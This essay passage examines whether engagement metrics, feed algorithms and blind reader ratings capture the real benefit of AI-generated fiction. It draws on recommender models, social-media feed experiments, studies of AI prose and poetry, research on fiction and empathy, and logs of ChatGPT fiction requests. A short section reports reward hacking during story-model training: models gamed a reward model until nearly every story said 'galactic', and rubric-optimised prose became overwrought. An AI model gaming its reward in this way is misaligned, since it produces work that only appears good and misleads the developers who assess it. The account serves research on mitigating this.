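
The problem arises even when a platform aims only to make its users happy, as the one in the model does, because it can measure how long they stay but not what they get out of it. If p were zero, longer sessions would mean happier users, so a platform that assumes people do what they want has good reason to lengthen sessions. An A/B test will seem to confirm each success, whether it came from p or from q. A charity or a browser plug-in chosen by the user would have the same problem if it relied on the same data.

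Counting how many people come back adds some information about benefit, because people who foresee a bad session stay away. But someone who underestimates their own impulsiveness won't foresee it. At p = 0.9, they would keep opening the app and lose 4 each time, and the number of return visits would still look excellent.

According to a theorem in the paper, the most engaging content can fall short of the best content in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may hold the reflective side's interest for longer while giving less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. So engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. Suppose p is never above 0.1, every chapter's value is within 0.01 of 1.5, and the best session for the reader lasts ten chapters. A companion result then implies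 that maximising engagement lowers the reader's utility by at most about 0.4, from a best possible value of nearly 5. A collection of self-contained short stories of even quality might come close to these conditions. A serial full of cliffhangers probably has too high a p. Political essays can differ too much in value, since one may inform its readers and the next mislead them.

Moreishness can also benefit readers. Suppose suspense makes each chapter better as well as harder to put down, so that v = 1.5 + p. With W and q as before, raising p from zero to about 0.68 lengthens sessions from 10 chapters to 12 and nearly doubles utility, from 5 to 9.7. Raising p further lowers utility, which reaches zero when sessions last about 24 chapters. The developer should therefore stop at 12 chapters, but can't identify that point from session lengths alone.

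The model makes the harsh assumption that unwanted chapters have no value. A reader who meant to stop at eleven may still enjoy what they read at midnight, and a hedonist would count that enjoyment. If each of those chapters gave 0.8 of pleasure, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 would lower utility only from 4.8 to 4.2, so more moreishness would still make the reader worse off, but only slightly. The model can't be used to determine whether a late-night chapter is worth nearly as much as the sleep it replaces, because that depends on the particular reader.

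For persuasive content, the model may overstate how well engagement indicates benefit, because it assumes that the reflective side reliably judges what each item is worth. But someone can calmly and deliberately want more of an argument that is misleading them. Even engagement that comes entirely from q would then not show benefit.

### How far ahead a user must plan

In Kleinberg's model, the reader can only stay or leave, but real users also try to influence what they get next, for instance by skipping things. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the model to ask when this works. In the extended model, the user's reflective side decides whether to start an item, and impulse decides how long they stay with it. An algorithm that maximises engagement offers either a tempting item or a more rewarding one, and uses each response to infer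 what sort of user it has. Users who accept the tempting item get more like it. To change that, they have to refuse it, giving up a smaller reward now for better recommendations later.

When other people's behaviour has led the algorithm to favour the tempting item, refusing it benefits only users who plan far enough ahead. If the better item is worth r(b) and the tempting one r(a), the user's planning horizon must exceed r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)) interactions. A reader who would get 1 from the better story and 0.8 from the tempting one must look more than five stories ahead. If the tempting story is worth 0.95, the reader must look more than twenty ahead, but also loses little by giving in. Readers with shorter horizons accept what the algorithm offers, and their behaviour then reinforces its recommendations.

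Steering the algorithm is easier when readers can object with little effort. Suppose pressing a "not interested" button takes 0.1 in effort, and the tempting story would hold the reader for twice as long as the better one. Under Shirali's formula, the required horizon falls from five stories to 3.5, because the reader can signal disinterest without refusing everything tempting. The model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm can already predict how users behave, so real readers may find steering harder than this calculation implies.

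### What Twitter's ranking promoted

Field evidence that engagement diverges from people's stated wishes comes mostly from social media. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 audit of Twitter's algorithm, which ranked posts by predicting what users would do with them, such as replying, reposting or lingering. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

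Twitter's experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform than a chronological feed did. Participants wanted the algorithm's posts only slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and for political posts they preferred the chronological selection (by 0.18). The algorithm's posts expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). These posts left readers angrier, but also a little happier.

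Engagement was therefore a reasonable guide to some of what people wanted to see, but it failed on politics, the part of Twitter that most resembles persuasive writing. The evidence is limited because participants answered questions about twenty posts, which is unlike scrolling, and they were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's posts by stated preference, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because posts from the other political side dropped out. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. If a model wrote political essays to suit readers' stated wishes, the essays might likewise become more pleasant and more one-sided.

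Later experiments have measured outcomes closer to benefit. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users of X (formerly Twitter) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made some of their political opinions more conservative. It had no significant effect on their wellbeing. The rise in engagement was small, so any resulting change in wellbeing may have been too small to detect, but the result doesn't support the idea that more engaged users are better off.

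Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports on another experiment, in which 2,000 Bluesky users spent the eight weeks around the 2024 American election with one of three feeds. After the election, the feed built to maximise engagement contained nearly 80% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed, and people enjoyed Bluesky less with it than with a feed that played down toxic posts and the most prolific posters. Stanford University (2026) describes a possible reason from a study of X. People look for content that fits their values but react to content that offends them, and X's algorithm tended to amplify posts that conflicted with users' own stated values.

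### When the story is written for one reader

Twitter's algorithm could only rank posts that people had already written, whereas a language model can write whatever it predicts a reader will respond to. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes the boundary between choosing items and creating them as increasingly blurred.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, now generates video adverts as well as selecting them. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, which predicts which subjects and styles a viewer will like and produces a video to match. In training, the system's main reward comes from clicks, likes, purchases and predicted engagement. Technical quality and fit with the viewer's predicted interests are minimum standards, so the system loses reward for falling below them but gains nothing for exceeding them. The company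 tested it on a platform with more than 400 million daily users, where it earned up to 1.87% more advertising revenue than a strong system that picked from existing videos. About half of that gain came from a better way of classifying videos, which had raised revenue by 0.9% before the system generated any. The test shows that a company can use engagement to decide what gets made at scale, but because Cheng and colleagues measured revenue, it provides little evidence of what viewers got from the videos.

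A generator can also produce far more candidates than any library holds, but in the bell-curve example, going from a thousand stories to a million raises the best one only from about 3.2 to 4.9 standard deviations above average. A bigger difference is that the developer can change what kinds of story are available. Novelists also try to attract audiences, and Milli and colleagues point out that ranking algorithms influence what people post. But novelists have other reasons to write too, and they can't revise a book for each reader based on where that reader stopped reading.

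Writing for one person also removes a safeguard that popularity provides. Features that strongly attract only a few people have little effect on a book's average rating, but a story tuned to one reader can be full of them. That reader may, for example, be unable to resist a character who always takes their side. Personalisation could also increase benefit, for example if a story dealt with the reader's own bereavement in a way they could bear. In the selection example, personalisation can widen the spread of both A and B. But if the reward consists of clicks and reading time, benefit increases only where it happens to produce more of them.

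AI-generated serials don't have to end. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the break reminders that some platforms offer as items with low moreishness (little pull to keep going), which give users a chance to reflect and leave. The end of a novel gives readers a similar chance. A developer can remove it by never ending the story, and can also adjust the suspense of each chapter to the individual reader.

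AI generation might make steering easier, though. In Shirali's model, steering takes a lot of effort when other people's behaviour has set the algorithm's defaults, and a system that learned from one reader alone would not have that problem. The reader could also ask for chapters that end quietly, which takes about as much effort as pressing a button. Asking will help only if the developer has trained the model to give such requests more weight than predicted reading time.

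## What do readers' ratings of AI-generated fiction measure?

The thousand-story calculation split each rating into benefit and other appeal. Real ratings aren't split this way, but researchers can change one thing at a time, such as who reads a story or whose name appears on it, and see whether the ratings change. Most of these experiments have used passages of a few hundred words or less. The results suggest that ratings of AI fiction mainly measure a passage's first impression on a particular kind of reader.

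### Trained readers and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI prose with the work of 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each wrote up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. They all worked from the same twenty sample passages, description of the author's style and outline of what should happen. Readers then saw two unlabelled excerpts, one human and one AI, and chose the better written. In a separate task they also saw the real author's passage and chose the closer imitation.

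The 28 writers were the trained readers, though they never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates from an online research panel. The researchers later fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time, and repeated the comparison. The two rounds produced 10,920 judgements.

| Model and question | Readers | Odds ratio (above 1 favours AI) | Share choosing AI | Agreement (kappa) |
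|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | Trained | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted, quality | General | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted, style | Trained | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Prompted, style | General | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | Trained | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, style | Trained | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned, style | General | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

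The odds ratios make these preferences look stronger than they are. Each ratio divides the odds that a reader picks the AI excerpt by the odds that they pick the human one, which makes it the square of the ordinary odds. If readers choose the AI excerpt 70% of the time, the odds are 70/30 (2.33) for the AI excerpt and 30/70 (0.43) for the human one, and the ratio is 5.4. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the shares for the fine-tuned models, and working backward from the odds ratios gives approximate shares for the prompted ones. Trained readers who "strongly preferred" human writing still chose the AI excerpt about a quarter of the time.

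The results also depend on how researchers count readers' judgments. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) gives majority verdicts for a comparison with the same design and number of pairs. When the AI was only prompted, a majority of trained readers favoured the human text in 82.7% of pairs, and a majority of general readers did so in 44.0%. Fine-tuning cut the gap between the groups from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7.

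Kappa measures how far readers agree beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The general readers' kappa was 0.08, so two of them looking at the same pair would pick the same excerpt only about 55% of the time, compared with about 51% by chance. Two trained readers would agree about three-quarters of the time. The general readers did prefer AI text overall, but that preference barely helps predict which of two passages any one of them would like. They may have agreed so little because their tastes differ, as the researchers expected, or because some people chose carelessly, although the researchers screened out anyone who rushed and made everyone explain their choices.

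The trained readers' agreement on quality rose to 0.67 after the AI models were fine-tuned, even though their preferences were now split almost evenly between human and AI text. The excerpts they agreed were good came from both sources, which makes it less likely that they were simply voting against whatever looked machine-written.

Sounding like AI did count against the prompted excerpts, though. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of them but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more machine-like a prompted excerpt was by Pangram's measure, the less trained readers liked it, but this made little difference to general readers. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect among trained readers, and for almost none of it after fine-tuning.

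The fine-tuning result rests on only 30 AI passages, one for each author. The human passages were also imitations, by writers paid $75 a passage, so the study doesn't show that anyone would prefer an AI imitation of Atwood to Atwood's own work. Readers were asked which passage was better written, and they can think a passage is well written without wanting to read a whole book like it.

### Easy poems and authors' names

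Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, compared poems by ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky, with imitations by ChatGPT-3.5, which is far weaker than today's models. For each poet, they used five lesser-known poems and the first five imitations the model produced. In one experiment, 696 people rated poems for 14 qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Those who knew nothing about the authorship preferred the AI poems.

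Porter and Machery suggest that readers rated the AI poems higher partly because they were easier to understand. In a second experiment, participants guessed who wrote each poem, and they complained more often that the human poems didn't make sense. About 90% of participants read poetry a few times a year at most.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, read all fifty AI poems and strongly disliked them. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), he found hardly one original thought or phrase in them, and 42 consisted only of four-line stanzas. But he accepts that readers preferred the AI poems partly because they were easier, and adds that preferring a cheery, shallow poem "may be perfectly reasonable". He also suspects that the result depended on the choice of poets, several of whom are difficult, and that Longfellow or Robert Frost might have done better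 against ChatGPT. The ratings therefore partly measured how much someone with little practice could get from a poem in one reading. Being rewarding on one reading is a merit, but ratings made at that point don't measure what a difficult poem offers on later readings.

Porter and Machery also varied what people believed about the author. According to the journal's press release, published by Nature Asia, participants who thought a poem was by an AI rated it lower on 13 qualities than participants who thought a person had written it, regardless of who actually wrote it. So the ratings partly measured people's beliefs about who wrote the poem.

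In short fiction this effect may be much weaker. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two summery stories of about 200 words. They gave each participant one story and attributed it to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", to Claude, or to no one. Among the 254 people in the analysis, average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no name. Differences this small could be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to detect them reliably. The results rule out a large drop in ratings from crediting stories like these to AI, but not a slight one.

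The name did change how much work people thought had gone into the story. Typical guesses were 148 minutes for J. Taylor, 75 for the unnamed author and 6 for Claude. People who guessed a longer time also enjoyed the story more, even among those who believed Claude had written it. Todasco and Cesare think readers reward effort, but people may instead have guessed a longer time because they enjoyed the story.

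The average also hid the fact that participants who were cool towards AI were less willing to recommend a story with Claude's name on it, while enthusiasts were not. The analysis excluded 43 of the original 300 participants because they could not correctly say who the author was supposed to be. Many people reading something short for a small payment evidently take little notice of the byline. Someone choosing a novel to read over a fortnight may care much more about who wrote it.

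### From excerpts to whole books

The evidence for a general preference for AI prose comes almost entirely from short passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind New York Times quiz, also based on short passages, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI text. They say they limited their own excerpts to 450 words because an excerpt isolates voice and style, and because the models of the time could not keep a long narrative coherent without help.

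An excerpt cannot show everything a novel has to do. Elkins (2026), in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, argues that events in a good plot should surprise readers when they happen and seem inevitable afterwards. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy's letter shocks Elizabeth, but it also explains Wickham's earlier evasiveness. A reader who saw only the early scene with Wickham, or only the letter, could judge the sentences but not whether the author had prepared the surprise.

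Longer stories expose weaknesses in many models. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, asked a range of models for stories of up to 12,000 words. At 8,000 words and above, most of the models with public weights wrote worse stories, stopped well short of the requested length, or both. While training their own model, the researchers also noticed that short stories could earn inflated scores because they had fewer sentences that could contain mistakes. Excerpts have the same advantage. The decline is not inevitable, since their model trained only on stories of up to 4,000 words but kept most of its quality at 12,000.

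In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), researchers had a model plan a book and then write it, and checked each chapter against its plan. The chapters just after the first scored between 59.7% and 65.5% for following their plans, and the last chapter evaluated scored only 50.8%. Someone who read and rated only chapter two could not have known about this decline. The researchers judged the books too unreliable, although drifting from a plan isn't always bad and human novelists often do it. Elkins cautions, from an unfinished study of complete AI novels, that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on how people prompt it and organise the work, so some failures may come from the method rather than the model.

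Readers' verdicts on long texts are hard to collect in large numbers. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026), keen fiction readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts from published books. They preferred the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons (68%) when they read closely, and in 19 of 30 (63%) when they read for immersion. Only the first result is statistically significant, because the second rests on so few comparisons. The AI translations also varied more in quality within a book, so a short sample could easily have made them look better or worse than they were. People wrote all the original stories, so this experiment tested only the wording.

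Researchers can save money by using existing reviews. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) draws on ratings and reviews of 600 newly published novels, in which readers mentioned more than 1,000 aspects of the books. The reviews cover whole books, but they come from people who chose the book and cared enough to write about it, so they are hard to compare with ratings from people who were given a random passage.

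In the experiments on excerpts, poems and labels, readers gave their ratings right after reading. Nobody asked them a month later whether they remembered the story, had reread it or had thought about it since. Testing whether fiction changes its readers for the better requires a different kind of experiment.

### Striking sentences

One explanation for the difference between trained and general readers is that developers have trained models to impress people quickly. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued this in "Hydrogen Jukeboxes", an essay about the fiction of R1, a model DeepSeek released in early 2025. R1's stories were crammed with what the essay calls "eyeball kicks", the poet Allen Ginsberg's phrase for flashy images that seize the reader's attention. In one such image, a jar of someone's laughter breaks and the sound pools on the floor like amber.

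Many images in AI-generated fiction sound literary only at first glance. They follow a recipe that attaches something abstract, such as grief or memory, to something solid, such as scaffolding or silk. The recipe is easy for a model to learn and works on nearly any subject. If raters compare short samples and reward the one that sounds more like literature, training will favour the recipe, and the model will use it throughout its writing. A rater sees it only once or twice, but over a whole book it appears hundreds of times, and the images begin to crowd out the story. *AI Can't Write Good Fiction*, a 2025 essay, makes the related complaint that models fall into the most obvious choice at every level, from the idea of a story to its wording.

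Essays like these rely on one person's reading of a handful of stories, and outsiders can only guess at how the models got their habits. Two training experiments from 2026 provide better evidence. Rajendhran and colleagues trained their story model on scores from another model, which applied a written rubric. They found that models optimised for the rubric's positive qualities, such as a distinctive voice and emotional richness, wrote "systematically purple prose", so they added a penalty for overwrought language. Because an AI judge gave the scores, hasty human raters can't be the whole explanation for such prose. Optimising hard for a list of good qualities seems to be enough to produce it.

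Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model to write short stories using scores from a reward model, which had been trained on people's preferences between stories. The reward model's scores rose throughout training, but scores on an outside writing test peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

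Someone who rates stories one or two at a time has no reason to mark down a galactic story, because nothing is wrong with it on its own and the rater never sees the others. Elkins describes a similar case, a study of 11,800 stories from one model in which the same plot kept recurring: someone in a small town solves a minor problem by reconnecting with tradition. Any one of those might have earned a good rating. A reader with a nightly serial is much better placed than a rater to notice the repetition, although *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) finds that some heavy ChatGPT users repeatedly ask for variations on the same story, so not everyone minds.

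Baldo and colleagues reduced the problem by having another model read batches of stories during training and write penalties for habits that the reward model seemed to be encouraging. With these penalties, the final score on the outside test was 60.5. But most of the evidence in this line of work comes from other automated systems, which have their own limitations. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a judge model trained on votes on Reddit stories as its standard, and warns that agreeing with this judge doesn't establish that people would find the writing good. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports that its reward model still has difficulty picking the best of several similar, high-quality AI stories, which is what a developer choosing between drafts needs it to do.

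### Whose taste should count?

There is some truth to the view that trained readers measure real quality while everyone else falls for tricks. Trained readers may dislike a trick because they have seen it so often. If so, their ratings predict how a general reader will feel after fifty AI stories, which would make them useful even to people with no interest in literature. Researchers could test this by giving the same people AI stories for several months and checking whether their ratings fall.

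Tiring of something doesn't show that it was bad. Rhyme, bright colours and happy endings please nearly everyone at first. If artists must give up each easy pleasure as soon as experts are bored with it, they will end up making things that very few people can enjoy. It is far from clear that those few enjoy them more than a child enjoys a simple song.

Experts can also be less independent than they appear. Davis recalls an experiment that the critic I. A. Richards published in 1929, in which students commented on poems without knowing who had written them. They responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne, whose reputation was then at its height, and gave a good deal of praise to a bombastic poem by the popular poet Alfred Noyes. The students were not critics, but they had chosen to study literature. The 28 trained readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues came from a small group of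 American programmes, and their agreement may owe something to what those programmes teach. They preferred the fine-tuned models' excerpts to the human ones by a modest margin, so their training did not make them loyal to human writing.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which introduces a collection of 317 million preference judgements, defines a field as creative if experts, rather than preset criteria, determine what its products are worth. Its examples of these experts are editors, juries and voters, who often disagree. A developer can use this definition to decide whose approval to seek, but not to determine whether a story that wins approval benefits readers more than one that doesn't.

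One reader can make both kinds of judgement about the same story, as an exchange under the online essay *LLMs and Literature* shows. The essay's argument is that writing has value if it makes people think or feel, whoever or whatever wrote it, just as a sunset can move us though nobody intended it. A commenter who thought models were bad at metaphor tested this by having Claude write a 9,500-word fantasy romance. He could not tell what comparing sunlight to "long golden razors" was meant to convey, and he had seen the heroine's overly expressive tail in many other AI stories. But he read the story to the end and called it "reasonably fun to read".

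The reader's enjoyment matters more than his opinion of the razors in judging whether that story gave him a pleasant hour. His criticisms are more relevant to whether the story is worth rereading, or whether he would still enjoy stories like it in a year.

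## Does reading or co-writing AI fiction do people good?

A story can do its reader some good by teaching them something or helping them rest, even if nobody would want to reread it. In *To Prompt or Not to Prompt*, Jerrentrup and Villalba (2026) collect the benefits that researchers have claimed for fiction in general, then ask what changes when people have a model write stories for their own use. They report claims that fiction teaches readers about history and other ways of living, trains their empathy, eases anxiety and low mood, and makes them feel connected to the author and to other readers. Many people also expect reading to improve their language.

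All of these go beyond the pleasure of reading, so neither ratings nor reading time can test them.

| Claimed benefit | What a trial could measure | What to compare the AI story with |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding other people | Skill at judging what others feel, tested weeks later | Human-written fiction, nonfiction |
| Knowledge and perspective | Accuracy of beliefs about the people and places in the story | A factual article on the same subject |
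| Rest | Stress that evening, sleep that night, mood the next day | Television, a walk, an early night |
| Language | Vocabulary and comprehension over a school year | Published books of similar difficulty |
| Contact with an author's mind | Loneliness, and how often readers discuss what they read | A story whose human author the reader knows of |

A trial can't fully settle whether readers lose something when a story has no human author. On desire theories, which hold that well-being consists in getting what you want, a reader who wanted a human author misses out when the story is AI-generated, however it makes them feel.

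### Fiction and understanding other people

The best-known research on these claims concerns whether fiction helps readers understand other people. In 2013 the psychologists David Comer Kidd and Emanuele Castano published five experiments on this in *Science*. According to CultureCase (2014), a website that summarises research on culture, they randomly assigned 114 people in one experiment to read three excerpts from literary fiction, three from popular fiction, or nothing, and the largest experiment had 356 participants. Participants then took tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel. The main one was the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people look at 36 photographs of eyes and choose which of four words best describes each person's state of mind. Kidd and Castano reported that people scored higher straight after reading literary fiction, but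 not after popular fiction or nonfiction.

Other researchers mostly failed to repeat this result. *Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?* (Panero and colleagues, 2016) pooled attempts by three research groups, with 792 participants, and found no advantage for literary fiction. Kidd and Castano objected that the groups had kept participants who never read the texts, and that random assignment had failed. The reply, *No support for the claim that literary fiction uniquely and immediately improves theory of mind*, points out that the original pattern didn't appear even in Kidd and Castano's preferred reanalysis of the data.

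FORRT's *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists six papers that tried to reproduce the 2013 findings and classes four as failures, one as mixed and one as a success. Kidd and Castano, who reported the original findings, also wrote the mixed one. Van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2018) reported the success in *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction on Theory of Mind*, but concluded from the pattern of p-values in the original paper that its evidential value was low.

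Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give more favourable results for fiction. *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024) summarises two earlier meta-analyses, by Dodell-Feder and Tamir and by Mumper and Gerrig, and adds two much larger ones. *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction* (Liu, 2026) pools only 12 studies and reports a somewhat higher estimate.

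| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2018) | 14 experiments on social understanding | 0.15 standard deviations |
| Wimmer and colleagues | 70 experiments on thinking skills of all kinds | 0.14 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.21) |
| Liu | 12 studies of empathy, theory of mind and helpful behaviour | 0.23 standard deviations (0.11 to 0.35) |
| Mumper and Gerrig (2017) | 30 studies of lifetime fiction reading | Correlation of 0.07 with empathy, 0.21 with theory of mind |
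| Wimmer and colleagues | 114 studies of lifetime fiction reading | Correlation of 0.16 with thinking skills of all kinds |

An effect of 0.15 standard deviations is small. On the eyes test, it is slightly less than one extra right answer out of 36. If you picked at random one person who had just read fiction and one who hadn't, the fiction reader would score higher about 54% of the time.

The effect's small size also helps explain why so many replications failed while the pooled effect stays above zero. Researchers need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 in a simple comparison. Panero and colleagues had about 200 in each of four groups, which is enough to cast doubt on a large effect but not on one this small. The pooled estimate may also be too high or too low. In the 70 experiments, only empathy and theory of mind showed significant gains.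 The gains were smaller when the comparison group read nonfiction instead of nothing, so some of them may come from reading of any kind.

The correlations with lifetime reading are harder to interpret. Sukumar (2016), on the blog OnFiction, notes that Panero and colleagues found that people who had read more fiction over their lives scored better on the eyes test. But people who understand others well may simply enjoy novels more. Wimmer and colleagues found the strongest link with verbal ability, which could mean that fiction builds vocabulary or that people with large vocabularies read more fiction. They leave the question of cause open. They also found larger correlations in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that the literature may exaggerate the link.

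### Priming or practice

Nearly all the experiments tested people just after they read one short text. *Reading about minds*, a review of this research, reports that the psychologist Raymond Mar thinks it too simple to expect one brief story to permanently improve a healthy adult's social abilities. Mar suggests that a story may instead briefly put readers in a frame of mind for thinking about people. If so, the higher scores could be real but fade within hours. A lasting benefit would have to come from years of practice, which none of these experiments has tried to provide.

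Longer reading assignments haven't shown a benefit so far. Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2022) had 104 people read a whole book over seven days and tested them before, immediately after and a week later. The three reading groups did not differ in how they changed, but with about 35 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed a small effect. *The impact of fiction reading* (2023) also found no social benefit from a period of assigned reading, and even lifetime reading was unrelated to social outcomes in its modest sample.

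Fiction can also teach people things that aren't true. Wimmer and colleagues cite several experiments in which readers picked up false information from stories, even though they knew authors invent things. They also describe Consoli's theory that very accessible fiction encourages shallow processing and so tends to have worse effects on what readers believe, whereas readers are more guarded with harder texts. If Consoli is right, the easiness that helped make ChatGPT's poems popular with casual readers would be a drawback of AI fiction as a way of learning about the world.

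### What experiments with AI stories have measured

The evidence above comes from research on fiction in general. Researchers who use AI-written stories have mostly asked how people respond while reading. For example, 1,682 people in an experiment described in Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) rated AI stories as slightly better and more engaging than human-written ones.

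Two projects come closer to the claimed benefits. The first, MIT Media Lab's *Disclosing AI Authors Shifts Attitudes and Empathy Towards Artificial "Experiences"*, describes four online studies with 985 participants. They examined how people's empathy differs between human-written and AI-written stories, and how it changes when people learn who wrote them. But readers can empathize with a story without getting better at understanding the people around them.

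Neuroscience News summarises *Can AI tell good stories?*, three experiments that compared stories from earlier research with ChatGPT's versions of them. Readers were about as absorbed in the AI versions in two experiments and less absorbed in the third. They argued less against the AI versions in two experiments and equally in the other. Labelling a story as AI-written made readers less absorbed and less likely to adopt beliefs that fitted the story. These experiments come closest to testing whether AI fiction gives people new perspectives, but they measured whether readers moved towards the story's view, which could be wrong.

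None of these experiments tested whether AI stories improve social understanding, knowledge, sleep or vocabulary. AI stories could well prime readers to think about other people just as human ones do, since they contain the same kinds of scenes and characters. But if fiction as a whole raises scores by 0.15 standard deviations and AI fiction by half that, a trial comparing the two would need about 2,800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A much smaller trial might be enough for rest or enjoyment, where an evening's reading probably has larger effects.

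Co-writing could bring its own benefits, because people can ask for stories that serve a purpose. One of Jerrentrup and Villalba's interviewees imagined asking for a thriller set in a colonial society where women had a very different role, and learning some history from it. But Jerrentrup and Villalba think people are more likely to ask for what they already like and leave out whatever troubles them. They can't say which kind of request is more common. Of the 65 German students they surveyed, a third knew that a model could write personalised fiction and none had ever asked for any.

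### What people ask ChatGPT to write

Actual requests are a better guide than students' guesses. *AI Fiction in the Wild*, by Neel Gupta, Maria Antoniak and Melanie Walsh, examines 573,453 English-language conversations with ChatGPT models, held from April 2023 to May 2024 on a free website whose users agreed to let researchers publish what they typed. A model classed 34% of the conversations as requests for fiction, and its labels closely matched the researchers' own on a sample. About half of the fiction requests were for fan fiction, which uses characters from existing books, games and shows, and more than a quarter were sexually explicit.

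Fiction made up 34% of the conversations, but 2% of the people who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell to 7.1%. The site also needed no login, so it may have attracted people who wanted to write things they'd rather not have linked to an account. The 34% figure therefore doesn't show that a third of ChatGPT's users want fiction.

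The heaviest users often repeated themselves. Among people with at least two fiction conversations, the average user's opening prompts were repetitive 42% of the time, compared with 69% for the top 2% of users and 85% for the ten most prolific. The most prolific user spent months on one scenario from the game *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, in which a schoolgirl unexpectedly goes into labour. This person started the scene thousands of times, often stopping mid-sentence so that the model would finish it.

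The *Doki Doki* user would score highly on any measure of engagement. Gupta and colleagues think that many such users enjoy seeing the same story turn out slightly differently each time. But they also describe "re-rolling", a gaming term for restarting until you get the result you want. The *Doki Doki* user usually restarted from the same prompt several times before adding part of one of the model's replies to it, as if that reply had finally been good enough. So someone who sends many requests may be enjoying the stories a lot or may be repeatedly disappointed by them, and the researchers say they would need to talk to users to find out.

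Repetition on this scale also occurs with human-written fiction. In Karl Berglund's study of audiobook records, one listener played Stieg Larsson's *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* trilogy over and over, for an average of more than five hours a day.

### Writing only for oneself

Gupta and colleagues worry more about solitude than repetition. They argue that AI may produce a "solipsistic reader-writer", who directs and reads a story with no other person involved. The novelist David Foster Wallace valued fiction as an exchange between one consciousness and another. The critic Mark McGurl holds that part of the point of a novel is to meet an author who is independent of us and doesn't simply do what we ask. A model trained to please its user offers much less resistance. Gupta and colleagues compare the result to pornography, because it is personal, instantly available and requires no one else.

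A sceptic could answer that this is just private pleasure. People have always daydreamed, reread favourite books and written stories that they never showed to anyone. Users who write long prompts are also actively involved in making the story. The median opening request for fiction was 103 words long. One user wrote 182 words about a news editor who travels back to the 1990s to stop her parents' forced marriage, including the scarf she buys at a market, and the model supplied the dialogue. It's hard to see why this should be worse for someone than imagining the same scene in bed.

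Fan fiction is only partly comparable to AI-generated fiction. It shows that wanting familiar characters, predictable endings and very particular combinations of the two is neither new nor strange. But fan fiction is also social. Writers post chapters, readers comment and suggest changes, and some fans love the community as much as the stories. A person who generates fan fiction alone gets the stories without the community. Daydreaming is a closer match, and it is harmless for most people, though not for everyone.

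The data can't show how many users were alone with their stories. Some may have shared them with friends or used them to prepare role-playing games, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Whether the solitude matters also depends on what the storytelling replaces. Someone who would otherwise have watched television alone loses no company by making up a story with ChatGPT, but someone who gives up a fan forum or a book club to do so might lose a good deal.

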